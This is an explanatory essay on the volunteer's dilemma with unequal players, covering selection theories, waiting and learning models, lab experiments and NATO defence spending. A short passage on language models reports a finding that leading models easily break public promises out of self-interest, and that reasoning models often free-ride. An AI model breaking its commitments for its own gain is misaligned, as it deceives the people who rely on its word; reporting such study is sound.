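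The strong firm might not be so sure of that. It should punish only if it sees more than a 40% chance that nobody else will. Suppose it thinks each other firm has a 30% chance of punishing, independently of the rest. With one other firm, the chance that nobody else will punish is 70%, so the strong firm should. With four others, that chance falls to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so it should wait. Diekmann accepts that the theory leaves out this diffusion of responsibility. In laboratory tests, Kawagoe, Takizawa and Yamamori (2023) found that the explanatory power of risk dominance was "not universal".

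Van Damme and Carlsson make a similar complaint about Güth's method in the stag hunt. In the simplest version of this game, each hunter can either take a hare worth x for certain or join a hunt for a stag, which pays 1 to each hunter only if everybody joins. Under Güth's method, the hunters settle for hares once x exceeds one half, however many hunters there are, even though a hunt that needs ten people is riskier than one that needs two. Güth himself thought this might be a serious deficiency. For three hunters, the threshold is about 0.38 if Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance is the only criterion, and one third in van Damme and Carlsson's own approach. All three methods agree when there are two hunters, so their agreement in two-player games is weak evidence that any of them is right about larger groups.

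Some selection theories don't favour the strong player. In Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, players revise their choices over time and sometimes make mistakes, which allows the group to move from one equilibrium to another. As mistakes become rare, the long-run volunteer may be a relatively high-cost player whose behaviour is more stable, rather than the player with the lowest cost.

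## How waiting and learning decide who acts

In theories of equilibrium selection, the players work out who should volunteer before anyone moves. In a power cut, however, people can wait ten minutes to see whether a neighbour calls, and where cuts are frequent, residents learn who usually does. When there is a deadline, waiting selects the strong player as the volunteer. Learning often does too, but it can also leave a weak player with the job.

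### Waiting for someone else to act

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, distinguishes games in which the players can watch one another from games in which they can't. When they can, each player decides how long to wait, hoping somebody else will act first but going without the good in the meantime. Economists call this a war of attrition.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, study this contest for jobs that nobody wants but somebody has to do. All players know each other's payoffs. If they can wait forever, any of them may end up volunteering, just as in the game without waiting. A deadline rules this out, because eventually only the strong player would still find acting worthwhile, and the others would no longer believe that player's threat never to act.

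Suppose that a good gives each of two players 10 a year from the moment one of them provides it until a deadline ten years away, so it is worth 100 to each if someone provides it now. Acting costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 50, no matter when they act. The strong player recovers its cost only if at least two years remain, so it will never act after year eight. The weak player needs at least five years, so it will never act after year five.

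The solution comes from reasoning backwards:

- **After year five**, the strong player knows that the weak one will never act. If nobody has acted yet, the strong player does so at once, since each further year of waiting would cost it 10 and gain it nothing.
- **At year four**, the weak player could act and get 10, which is six years of benefit minus the cost of 50. By waiting one more year for the strong player to act, it gets 50. It waits, and the strong player, expecting this, acts at year four.
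- **At year three**, the weak player would get 20 by acting and 60 by waiting a year. It waits again, so the strong player acts at year three.

The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so the strong player acts at the start. It gets 80 and the weak player gets 100.

Bilodeau and Slivinski prove the result for any number of players. Each player has a cut-off time after which acting no longer pays, and the player with the latest cut-off volunteers immediately. If the players don't discount the future and share a deadline T, the cut-off is T × (1 − K/U), so the player with the highest U/K has the latest one. Risk dominance selects the same player in a two-player game. Like risk dominance, this method gives no unique answer when two players tie for the latest cut-off.

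### What the waiting result needs

The argument works only if delay hurts everyone. If the strong player lost nothing by waiting until the last moment, it would have no reason to act early, and the weak player, still losing 10 a year, would do better to act at the start.

The players must also know when the game ends. Bilodeau and Slivinski's result holds for any finite deadline, however distant, so they consider the same outcome the most plausible one when there is no deadline. But a distant deadline requires the players to follow a long chain of reasoning and to trust one another to follow it too. *Volunteering a Public Service*, a later experiment, found that its subjects did not see this solution as the obvious way to play.

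Finally, the players must know one another's costs. In Bliss and Nalebuff's 1984 waiting game, by contrast, each player knows only its own cost, and there is an equilibrium in which the player with the lowest cost volunteers first, but only after a delay. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) note that wars of attrition with private information on both sides generally have a continuum of equilibria. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, narrows these to one by making small changes to the game, such as adding a time limit. Applied to a volunteer's dilemma, his result implies that the player whom the others believe to be strong acts almost at once, even if its true cost is higher than theirs.

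Even when all three conditions hold, the player with the highest U/K may not be the one who acts if the players have different horizons. Suppose the strong player, whose cost is 20, will leave after six years, while the weak player, whose cost is 50, will stay for all ten. The good is now worth 60 to the strong player and 100 to the weak one, so the strong player still has the better ratio, 3 against 2. But the strong player's cut-off is year four, and the weak player's is year five. After year four only the weak player would act, so by backward reasoning it volunteers at the start. Bilodeau and Slivinski make the same point about university departments, where professors close to retirement are less likely than younger colleagues to agree to be chair.

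They also conclude that, other things being equal, the most impatient player volunteers. This is true only if the players have the same ratio of discounted benefit to cost. If two players get the same yearly benefit and pay the same cost at the outset, the more impatient one takes longer to recover it. A player who pays 50 for 10 a year needs five years if it doesn't discount the future, but almost seven at a discount rate of 10%. Impatience that lowers the ratio in this way makes a player less likely to act.

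Preferences about who does the job make no difference in their model, as long as each player would rather let anyone else do it than do it themselves. If someone would volunteer just to keep a particular colleague from doing it, the game is no longer a war of attrition and the result doesn't apply.

### Why learning moves players away from the mixed equilibrium

Players who can't work out an equilibrium may still reach one by trial and error. In the running example, with costs of 20 and 80 for a good worth 100, learning magnifies almost any small departure from the mixed equilibrium.

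Imagine a large population of strong players and another of weak ones, who meet in pairs. In each population, the behaviour that earns more spreads. Write x for the share of strong players who act and y for the share of weak players who do. A strong player gets 80 by acting and 100y on average by free-riding, and a weak player gets 20 by acting and 100x by free-riding. Under the standard model of such learning, called replicator dynamics, the shares change at these rates:

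x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(80 − 100y)

y changes at the rate y(1 − y)(20 − 100x)

At the mixed equilibrium, where x is 20% and y is 80%, both of the last brackets are zero and nothing changes. If x rises slightly above 20%, free-riding becomes the better choice for weak players, so y falls. Once y is below 80%, acting becomes the better choice for strong players, so x rises further. The process ends with every strong player acting and every weak player free-riding. If x falls slightly instead, the process ends with every weak player acting and every strong player free-riding. The populations return to the mixed equilibrium only if both shares move away from it in the same direction and by almost exactly matching amounts, and chance would soon disturb that match.

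Where the populations end up depends on where they start. In this example, about 89% of all possible starting points lead to the equilibrium in which the strong players act. If half of the strong players act at first, the population reaches that equilibrium unless more than 96% of the weak players are also acting. If only 5% of the strong players act at first, the weak players end up acting whenever more than about 55% of them start out doing so. A fourfold difference in cost thus makes the strong players much more likely to end up acting, but doesn't guarantee it.

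He and colleagues apply the same dynamics to one strong player and any number of weak ones. They wanted to explain why the queen polices the eggs in some social insect species and the workers do so in others, although the queen counts as the strong player in both. In their model, the fully mixed equilibrium is always unstable. There can be two stable outcomes: either the strong player always provides the good, or it never does and the weak players randomise. Which one is reached depends on the starting state. They suggest that inheritance or early environment could set that state, as when a young hyena takes its social rank from its mother.

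The group does better when the strong player acts. In Diekmann's five-firm price cartel, if the strong firm takes on the job of punishing, it punishes every violation. If the four weak firms do it instead, each acts about 21% of the time, and about 40% of violations go unpunished.

He and colleagues assume that all the weak players behave alike, and the second outcome is stable only because of this assumption. If the weak players could learn separately, the same instability would arise among them, and one would end up doing the job while the others stopped. The assumption suits workers from a single colony better than it suits firms. Dropping it still wouldn't single out the strong player as the volunteer, because one weak player volunteering alone is also a stable outcome.

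*Asymmetric interaction and diverse forms in public goods production in volunteer dilemma* (2023) presents a later model in which players can exchange the strong and weak roles. Who provides the good again depends on the starting point. Strong players provide it if few of them initially free-ride, and weak players provide it if no strong player initially cooperates.

### Players who make mistakes

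Replicator dynamics stop once a population has settled, so history decides the outcome for good. Real players sometimes make mistakes, and these can move a group from one volunteer to another. Quantal response, a theory that Kawagoe and colleagues credit to McKelvey and Palfrey, assumes that better choices are likelier but not certain, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version:

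probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−G/s))

G is what the player expects to gain by acting rather than free-riding, and s is the amount of noise. The player acts half the time whatever the payoffs when s is very large, and almost always makes the better choice when s is close to zero. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) applies "noisy" decisions to the volunteer's dilemma, among other games.

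In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this way to the other's actual probability of acting. With s at 50 in the running example, the strong player acts 75% of the time and the weak player 25%. The weak player then expects 20 from acting and 75 from free-riding, so G is −55 and the formula gives the same 25%. With s at 20, the strong player acts 98% of the time and the weak player 2%. A second equilibrium, in which the weak player usually acts, appears only when s falls below about 5. Moderate noise therefore reverses the paradox of the mixed equilibrium by making the strong player more likely to act than the weak one.

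### When the more reliable player ends up with the job

In Myatt and Wallace's model, players revise their choices by quantal response to what the others currently do. As the noise in these responses shrinks, the group spends almost all of its time in the equilibrium that mistakes are least likely to break up. The long-run volunteer can be a relatively high-cost player, whom Myatt and Wallace call "reliable".

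In Kawagoe and colleagues' game, the strong player can spend 200 yen to gain 350, and the weak player can spend 400 yen to gain 600. Risk dominance selects the strong player as the volunteer, but the game can illustrate how a high-cost player might end up volunteering instead. Suppose that one player at a time, chosen at random, reconsiders its choice according to the formula above.

An arrangement with a regular volunteer can break down in two ways. The volunteer may stop by mistake, and the free-rider may step in before the volunteer resumes. Or the free-rider may act by mistake, and the volunteer may notice that its effort is unnecessary and stop. The table shows how much each mistake lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

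| Regular volunteer | Volunteer stops | Free-rider acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player** | 150 yen | 400 yen |
| **Weak player** | 200 yen | 200 yen |

The cheapest mistake matters most because it is the most common. With the noise s at 20 yen, a player who reconsiders makes a 150-yen mistake about once in 1,800 times and a 200-yen mistake about once in 22,000. The strong volunteer is about six times as likely to be dislodged as the weak one, even though either of two mistakes can dislodge the weak one. In the long run the weak player volunteers about 86% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the noise shrinks.

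The weak player is reliable in this example because its net gain from acting is 200 yen, compared with 150 yen for the strong player. Acting costs the weak player twice as much, but it would also lose more by stopping. Unlike risk dominance, this result depends on measuring both players' losses in the same unit and assuming that both are equally prone to a mistake of a given size.

The exception also requires the weak player to have the larger stake. Myatt and Wallace find that more efficient players provide the good when higher values go with lower costs. In the two-player version, a player with a lower cost and at least as high a benefit loses more by stopping than its rival would, and the rival loses more by acting needlessly. In the running example, where the benefits are equal, the smallest loss from a mistake that could dislodge the strong player is 80, compared with 20 for the weak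 player. Learning with rare mistakes therefore leads to the strong player acting, wherever the pair began.

History and reliability can outweigh a low cost because the other players adapt to whoever is already acting. But players who look further ahead can break a settled arrangement. Suppose the running example is repeated, and a player who finds that nobody acted in one round will act in the next. A weak volunteer who stops acting loses 20 in that round and then gains 80 in every later one. A strong volunteer who stops loses 80 and then gains only 20 a round, so it needs four rounds to make up the loss. A weak player is therefore most likely to keep acting when the players only react to what has just happened, or when it can't go without the good for even one round.

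## What experiments show about who acts

The mixed equilibrium and risk dominance make opposite predictions about which of two unequal players is more likely to act, so even a small experiment can distinguish them. Students in Mannheim, Los Angeles, Zurich and Tokyo have played such games for money, and in most of the two-player versions the strong player acted far more often than the weak one. In larger groups, strong players often held back the first time they played.

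### Pairs

For his 1993 experiment, Diekmann recruited 328 students in the University of Mannheim cafeteria and gave each of them a questionnaire with one version of the game. A point was worth a tenth of a German mark, so a successful free-rider earned ten marks, about six dollars. He analysed the 301 students who correctly worked out what they would earn. Each student made a single choice without an actual partner, and Diekmann compared the share who chose to act in each role. In the running example, a good worth 100 costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 80. In that version, 27 of the 32 strong players acted (84%), but only 2 of the 27 weak players did (7%). In the mixed equilibrium, 20% of strong players and 80% of weak players would have acted.

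Healy and Pate had 144 undergraduates in Los Angeles play 24 rounds each, with new partners and newly drawn costs every round. The good was worth $1 and acting cost either 20 or 60 cents. They report in their introduction that strong players volunteered 91.9% of the time and weak players 6.5%, but the first figure comes from pairs and the second from groups of six. In pairs whose members knew each other's costs, the figures were 91.9% and 15.7%.

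In Zurich, Przepiorka and Diekmann had 252 subjects play a game about theft. One player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any one victim could recover everybody's money by paying to punish the thief. Punishing cost one victim 25 units and each of the others 35. The results below come from the first 15 rounds, because a fine introduced after that made theft much rarer.

Kawagoe and colleagues ran their games in Tokyo. Acting cost the strong player 200 yen and the weak player 400 in every version, and only the benefits changed. Fifteen pairs played each two-player version once.

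The table lists all the two-player results in descending order of the strong player's benefit-to-cost ratio divided by the weak player's.

| Place | U/K, strong and weak | Strong players who acted | Weak players who acted | Mixed equilibrium, strong and weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannheim | 10 and 2 | 95% | 19% | 50% and 90% |
| Mannheim | 5 and 1.25 | 84% | 7% | 20% and 80% |
| Los Angeles | 5 and 1.67 | 92% | 16% | 40% and 80% |
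| Tokyo | 3 and 1.5 | 87% | 13% | 33% and 67% |
| Zurich | 2 and 1.43 | 88% | Very few | 30% and 50% |
| Mannheim | 2.5 and 2 | 67% | 45% | 50% and 60% |
| Tokyo | 3 and 2.5 | 80% | 40% | 60% and 67% |
| Tokyo | 1.75 and 1.5 | 33% | 47% | 33% and 43% |

The strong player acted at least 84% of the time when its U/K ratio was at least double the weak player's. Only the last game fits the mixed equilibrium, and it has a simpler explanation. A player with no idea what the other will do might assume a 50% chance that the other acts, which makes acting worthwhile only if U/K is above 2. Both players' ratios were below 2 in that game, and nobody acted in 40% of the pairs.

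The experiments also test the mixed equilibrium more directly. With two players, it predicts that each will act more often when the other's cost is lower. In Mannheim, students with a cost of 50 acted less often instead, 61% of the time when the other player's cost was also 50, 45% when it was 40 and 19% when it was 10. In Los Angeles, students with a cost of 20 cents acted 51% of the time when paired with an equal and 92% when paired with someone whose cost was 60 cents, although the mixed equilibrium predicts a fall from 80% to 40%. Players evidently used the difference in costs as a cue to who should act, much as Schelling's focal points would suggest.

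*Egocentrism in the Volunteer's Dilemma* offers a different explanation. In its two experiments with unequal pairs, players' choices were consistent with focusing on their own highest possible payoff. That may describe some players, but people who looked only at their own payoffs would not have changed their behaviour when only the other player's cost changed.

The cue reduced the cost of providing the good more than it reduced failures to provide it. If the Mannheim students in the running example had met in random pairs, the good would have appeared about 85% of the time, almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium. But each pair would have earned a combined average of 148 points, instead of 100 in the equilibrium, because the player with the lower cost usually acted. The 16% of strong players who free-rode made a poor choice. So few weak players acted that free-riding was worth only 7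 points on average to a strong player, compared with 80 for acting.

### Larger groups

Diekmann's groups of five had one strong player with a cost of 40 and four weak players with a cost of 50. In these groups, 30% of the strong players acted, compared with 56% of the weak ones. In pairs with the same costs, the strong players acted more often, at 67% compared with 45% for the weak players. These pairs are the fair comparison for the groups, because the costs in the running example were much further apart.

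Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, because he had never seen so little free-riding in three earlier experiments with identical players. The same students showed nothing unusual in the questionnaire's prisoner's dilemmas, so they were not an especially cooperative group. The counts are also small, at 8 out of 27 strong players and 15 out of 27 weak ones. Kawagoe and colleagues report that this difference is significant at the 5% level, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above that threshold. For the pairs with the same costs, the p-value is about 0.09. These results don't establish whether strong or weak players volunteer more often when their costs are as close as 40 and 50.

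The strong player's own rate of volunteering fell from 67% in pairs to 30% in groups of five, and this drop is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). The selection theories leave out this diffusion of responsibility.

Two of the Tokyo games isolate the same effect, although Kawagoe and colleagues don't compare them. In one, a strong player who valued the good at 600 yen faced a weak player who valued it at 1,000. The other was the same except for a second weak player. The strong player acted in 12 of the 15 pairs but in only 4 of the 12 groups of three.

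| Players in the group of three | U/K, strong and weak | Strong players who acted | Weak players who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, two weak | 5 and 4.5 | 33% | 54% |
| One strong, two weak | 5 and 2.5 | 75% | 38% |
| One strong, two weak | 3 and 2.5 | 33% | 46% |
| Two strong, one weak | 5 and 4.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Two strong, one weak | 5 and 2.5 | 54% | 23% |
| Two strong, one weak | 3 and 2.5 | 45% | 50% |

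A single strong player still volunteered fairly reliably when its ratio was twice that of the others, but only a third of the time when the ratios were close. With two strong players, each acted about half the time whatever the ratios were. Selection theories don't determine which of two equally strong players should act, but that doesn't fully explain the figures. If the two strong players had randomised and the weak one had stayed out, each strong player would have acted 80% of the time in the first two of these games and 67% in the third.

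Healy and Pate's groups of six came closer to an equilibrium of this kind. Each group had three strong and three weak players. When the costs were known, the strong players acted 53.2% of the time and the weak ones 6.5%. In the equilibrium where only strong players randomise, the figures would be 55% and zero. No individual was very reliable, but if the players chose independently, at least one would have acted, and so provided the good, about 92% of the time. The strong players as a class did most of the volunteering, though often more than one player acted when one would have been enough.

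In Zurich, groups of five had a single strong member, who punished the thief 73% of the time. In groups of five identical players, all with the strong player's cost of 25, each punished only 24% of the time. Raising the other players' costs tripled how often a player punished, even though that player's own cost had not changed. The unequal groups also punished the thief more often than the equal ones, although most of their members had a higher cost.

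### Repetition

The 73% is an average over 15 rounds, and the rate rose over time. In the last five rounds, the strong player punished 84% of the time in groups of five and 90% in pairs, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that one person's advantage is obvious in a pair but takes longer to notice among five. They looked for this trend only after seeing the main results and call the analysis exploratory, so it needs replication.

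Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the results in Zurich and those in Mannheim and Tokyo when one strong player faced several weak ones. The students in Mannheim and Tokyo played each game once and chose without learning the results of earlier games. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the games differed in other ways. The strong player's ratio was 1.4 times the weak players' in Zurich and 1.25 times in Mannheim's groups of five, and getting stolen money back may feel more like a duty than earning points on a questionnaire does.

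The Zurich subjects learned a convention about a role. The experimenters formed new groups and drew new roles after every round, so nobody could acquire a personal reputation as the punisher. *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013), which reports an earlier experiment, similarly found that unequal costs let groups settle tacitly on their strongest member as the only punisher.

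Most research on norms looks at people who bargain over a rule or punish those who break it, but a pattern of behaviour must exist before anyone can punish departures from it. In *Take one for the team!* (2016), Diekmann and Przepiorka use the volunteer's dilemma to study how such patterns, which they call "latent norms", can emerge without discussion. Turn-taking among identical players would be one such norm, and leaving the job to the strong player another.

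The rotation of roles may have made that convention easier to accept. A Zurich subject who punished the thief as the strong player in one round could expect to free-ride as a weak player in many others, so the cost evened out over the session, as it would not for someone who was always the strong player. The same evening out applied in the Los Angeles experiment, where each student's cost changed from round to round.

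*Equitable Burden-Sharing in "Take-One-for-the-Team" Situations* examines what people think of that case. Participants imagined 63 rounds of a game in which the good is worth 80 coins to each of three players, and acting costs the strong player 10 coins and each of the two weak players 50. The group earns most, 14,490 coins, if the strong player acts every time. Participants preferred that the strong player act 45 times and each weak player 9 times, so that each earns 4,590 coins, even though the group then earns 720 coins less. They preferred this whether they imagined themselves as the strong player, a weak player or an outsider. Although these are opinions about an imaginary game, strong players who held this view and acted on it would volunteer in about 71% of rounds, and weak players would sometimes step in.

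### Which theory fits best

None of the experiments supports the mixed equilibrium for pairs with a clear difference in strength. Whether they support risk dominance depends on how it is interpreted. Diekmann concluded that it fits the two-player data well if it is taken to mean that a wider gap in payoffs makes the strong player more likely to act. Kawagoe and colleagues interpreted the theory literally and counted how often the equilibrium it selects occurred.

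In all nine games, risk dominance selects an outcome in which one strong player acts alone. This happened in 73% of groups in one game, 13% in another, and 8% in two of the three-player games. In three of the nine games, a weak player acted alone more often than a strong one. Risk dominance selects the same outcome however large the strong player's advantage is, so it can't explain why the results varied so much.

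Kawagoe and colleagues then tested several models that allow for mistakes. One was quantal response, in which players usually but not always make the better choice. Another added inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than the others. In the third, level-k, players reason only a few steps ahead. Those at the first step assume that everyone else decides by tossing a coin, and those at the second assume that everyone else is at the first. The table shows each model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so a lower score is better.

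| Model | Mannheim data | Tokyo data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 253.9 | 406.7 |
| Inequality aversion | 256.0 | 410.4 |
| Level-k, one step | 288.3 | 413.6 |
| Level-k, two steps | 317.5 | 422.8 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 560.8 | 474.6 |

The mixed equilibrium comes last by a wide margin. It is the only model in the table without an adjustable parameter, but this disadvantage is small compared with the gap, because the penalty for a parameter is only two points.

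Quantal response fits best by only a small margin. The inequality-aversion model contains it as a special case and fits slightly better before the penalty for complexity, but the estimated dislike of inequality was not significantly different from zero in either dataset. The results therefore give no sign that a concern for equal earnings influenced these one-shot choices. In a version published in 2023, Kawagoe and colleagues added regret aversion to the comparison, and quantal response still fitted best.

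The table leaves out risk dominance because a theory that rules out an action gets an infinitely bad score as soon as one player takes it. So the comparison doesn't show that quantal response is better than a version of risk dominance that allows for some error. The two theories hardly conflict in two-player games, because the main quantal response equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks.

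The advantage of quantal response is that it responds to the size of the payoffs and of the group. For the Mannheim data, Kawagoe and colleagues estimate the noise at about 33 points. With that value, the formula for quantal response gives the following rates of acting:

| Mannheim game | Strong, predicted and observed | Weak, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, costs 20 and 80 | 89% and 84% | 11% and 7% |
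| Pairs, costs 40 and 50 | 66% and 67% | 38% and 45% |
| Fives, costs 40 and 50 | 38% and 30% | 30% and 56% |

With a single level of noise, the model reproduces both the strong player's dominance in the running example and most of its decline in groups of five. Its one large error is on the 56% figure for weak players in groups of five, which Diekmann himself distrusted.

Quantal response fits the Tokyo results less well. The estimated noise is about 258 yen, more than the strong player's entire cost of acting. The model predicts that strong players act more often than weak ones in all nine games, but in five of them the weak players acted more often. In those five games combined, 41% of strong players and 51% of weak players acted, a difference that could easily be chance. These results suggest that when the ratios are close, strength has little effect on what people do the first time they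 play, and that quantal response slightly overstates that effect. Kawagoe and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the data.

### Nurses, chimpanzees and language models

There is less evidence from outside the student laboratory, but most of it is consistent with the laboratory results. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present, but trained nurses were equally likely to help either way. Helping is easier for a nurse than for a student, and a nurse's help is probably more effective. Training also brings a professional duty to help, so the result can't be attributed to ease alone.

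Przepiorka and Diekmann also cite an experiment by Schneider, Melis and Tomasello (2012) with groups of chimpanzees. When one animal's effort was enough to benefit the group, the highest-ranking member acted alone. High-ranking chimpanzees also had lower costs of cooperating, so the result is consistent with the theory. But because rank and cost were correlated, we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

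Researchers have recently begun to have language models play the game. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), five models play ten rounds with a benefit of 8 and a volunteering cost of 3, and the benchmark records whether they settle into fixed roles. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. One of its games is a version in which a volunteer gets nothing, a free-rider gets $1 if somebody else volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. *Coopshift* varies the cost of volunteering from one eighth to seven eighths of the benefit. In all three, every member of a group has the same payoffs, so none tests whether a strong model acts more often than a weak one.

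*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often free-ride in a public goods game. The same may not be true in a volunteer's dilemma, where careful reasoning could just as well lead a strong player to conclude that nobody else will act, and so to act itself. In a standard public goods game, by contrast, free-riding gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do.

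### Assigned strength and small stakes

In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who is strong and usually tells everyone. Healy and Pate also ran sessions in which players knew only their own cost. In pairs of one strong and one weak player, the strong one acted 77% of the time in these sessions, compared with 92% when both costs were known, and the weak one acted 38% of the time, compared with 16%. Outside the laboratory, costs are often private, and someone who doesn't want to volunteer has a reason to exaggerate them, but none of these experiments let players make claims about their costs.

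The experiments also provide much more evidence about low costs than about high stakes. In Mannheim, Los Angeles and Zurich, the good was worth the same to every player, and in Tokyo the strong player always had the lower cost. Nobody tested a player who was strong only because they had more to lose without the good. The Tokyo data do suggest that stakes matter. In three comparisons between games, only the weak players' benefit changed, rising from 600 to 1,000 yen or from 1,000 to 1,800. Weak players acted more often in all three when their benefit was higher, and their overall rate rose from 27% to 52%. In one comparison, the strong player's rate also fell from 75% to 33%.

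The sums were small. The Tokyo students earned an average of about 1,276 yen, or roughly ten dollars, for an hour, and a failure in Los Angeles cost each player at most a dollar. It isn't clear how people would behave if the stakes were far higher. If the noise in their choices stayed the same in money terms, raising every payoff in the running example tenfold would make both players much more precise, and a strong player who expected the weak one to wait would almost certainly act. But at that precision, quantal response also has a second equilibrium, in which the weak player does the job at four times the strong player's cost. If the noise instead grew in proportion to the stakes, behaviour wouldn't change.

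## Whether the most powerful states have carried shared burdens

Researchers have studied for sixty years how allies share the burden of defence. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when a small group wants a common good, the member with the most to gain may pay for it alone while the others free-ride. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones.

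### Contributions of any size

Unlike a volunteer, who either acts or doesn't, the members of Olson's groups choose how much to give. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, illustrate the effect with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can each buy defence that protects both. Suppose a unit of defence costs 4.2. Big Atlantis values the first unit at 10, the second at 9, the third at 8 and so on. Little Atlantis values every unit half as much. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy six units and Little Atlantis two. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys six, and Little Atlantis buys none because a seventh would be worth only 2 to it. Big Atlantis therefore pays the whole cost and gets two thirds of the benefit.

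This is the only equilibrium. If Little Atlantis supplied two units and Big Atlantis four, Little Atlantis would gain by cutting back, since the sixth unit is worth only 2.5 to it. Big Atlantis would then make up the difference. In a volunteer's dilemma, the weak player can be the one who has to act, because its one act provides the whole good and leaves the strong player nothing to add. When contributions can be any size, a small member can't satisfy a large one this way. Olson's argument therefore supports a firmer prediction than the volunteer's dilemma that the player with the largest stake will act.

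It also predicts that the group will get too little. The two allies together value a seventh unit at 6 and an eighth at 4.5, both more than the cost, but neither ally will buy them.

The real division of costs is likely to be less extreme. An ally that gets free defence has money to spare and will usually spend some of it on defence. In an all-out war it may not cut back at all, and Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain kept up its war effort after 1941 as American forces grew. But in peacetime the large ally has little leverage, because carrying out a threat to cut its own forces would hurt it more than anyone else.

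### What NATO members spend

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the argument on 1964 figures for 14 members of NATO, the American-led military alliance. The United States, by far the largest, spent 9.0% of its national income on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. They ranked the members by income and by the share of it spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.490, just large enough to be statistically significant, on a scale where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635.

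With so few countries, a single country can change the result. Portugal, the second-smallest member, spent 7.7% while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Leaving out Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to 0.73, but leaving out the United States instead lowers it to 0.36, which isn't significant.

Their evidence on shared depots and pipelines is more persuasive. The allies split these costs by agreed percentages, so a member that wanted one more pipeline paid only a fraction of its price. Under this arrangement, larger members tended to pay smaller shares of their income (a correlation of −0.538). A general American enthusiasm for defence wouldn't explain that reversal. But most of the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, and the host countries kept them, which gave smaller members another reason to pay.

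Later researchers found that the link between size and spending faded. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, review tests that mostly show no significant correlation after about 1967. That year NATO replaced its reliance on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation with "flexible response", which gave ordinary forces a larger role. A nuclear threat can protect every ally at once, but troops on a border mainly protect the country behind them, so small allies had more reason to pay for their own. Sandler and Shimizu found almost no correlation from 1999 to 2009 and a first sign of one in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence that small allies were exploiting large ones from 2011 to 2017.

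Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, doubt that such correlations reveal free-riding. Unlike Denmark, the United States has military interests all over the world, so it would probably spend a larger share even if no ally were free-riding. They instead measured how the smaller allies' spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988. Most of these allies did free-ride, in that their budgets grew less than proportionately, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the mid-sized ones.

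The effect seems modest. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis) estimates that if all the other members permanently raise their spending by 1%, a member cuts its own by a total of 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. The evidence for free-riding is even weaker outside NATO. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that economically small members free-ride.

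The latest spending figures don't correspond to country size either. The table combines Olson and Zeckhauser's data with NATO's estimates for 2026, as reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) and Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026).

| Country | Share of national income spent on defence, 1964 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Germany (West Germany in 1964) | 5.5% | 2.69% |
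| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| Poland | Not a member | 4.68% |
| Latvia | Not a member | 4.92% |
| Estonia | Not a member | 5.11% |
| Lithuania | Not a member | 5.33% |

The four countries with the highest shares in 2026 all border Russia, a pattern that AFP's *In NATO, the closer to Russia, the more spent on defence* (2025) had already described. In the simplest version of the theory, Lithuania would add almost nothing to the $850 billion that the United States spends. Lithuania is presumably spending to protect its own border, and perhaps also in case the United States does not come to its defence.

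The United States still accounts for a larger share of NATO's defence spending than of its income. According to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, it had 52% of the alliance's total income and 60% of its defence spending. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964 work out at 60% of the income and 71% of the spending, so the excess has hardly changed relative to the American share of income. These figures don't show how much of the excess is a burden carried for the allies and how much serves American interests elsewhere.

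### One dominant state, or several middling ones

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a similar argument about the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a country that would keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. Britain had done this before but no longer could, and the United States was able to but unwilling. Other scholars developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order depends on a single dominant state, or hegemon, to supply it. But the United States raised its tariffs in 1930, when it had the world's largest economy, so Kindleberger's own example shows that the most powerful state may not volunteer.

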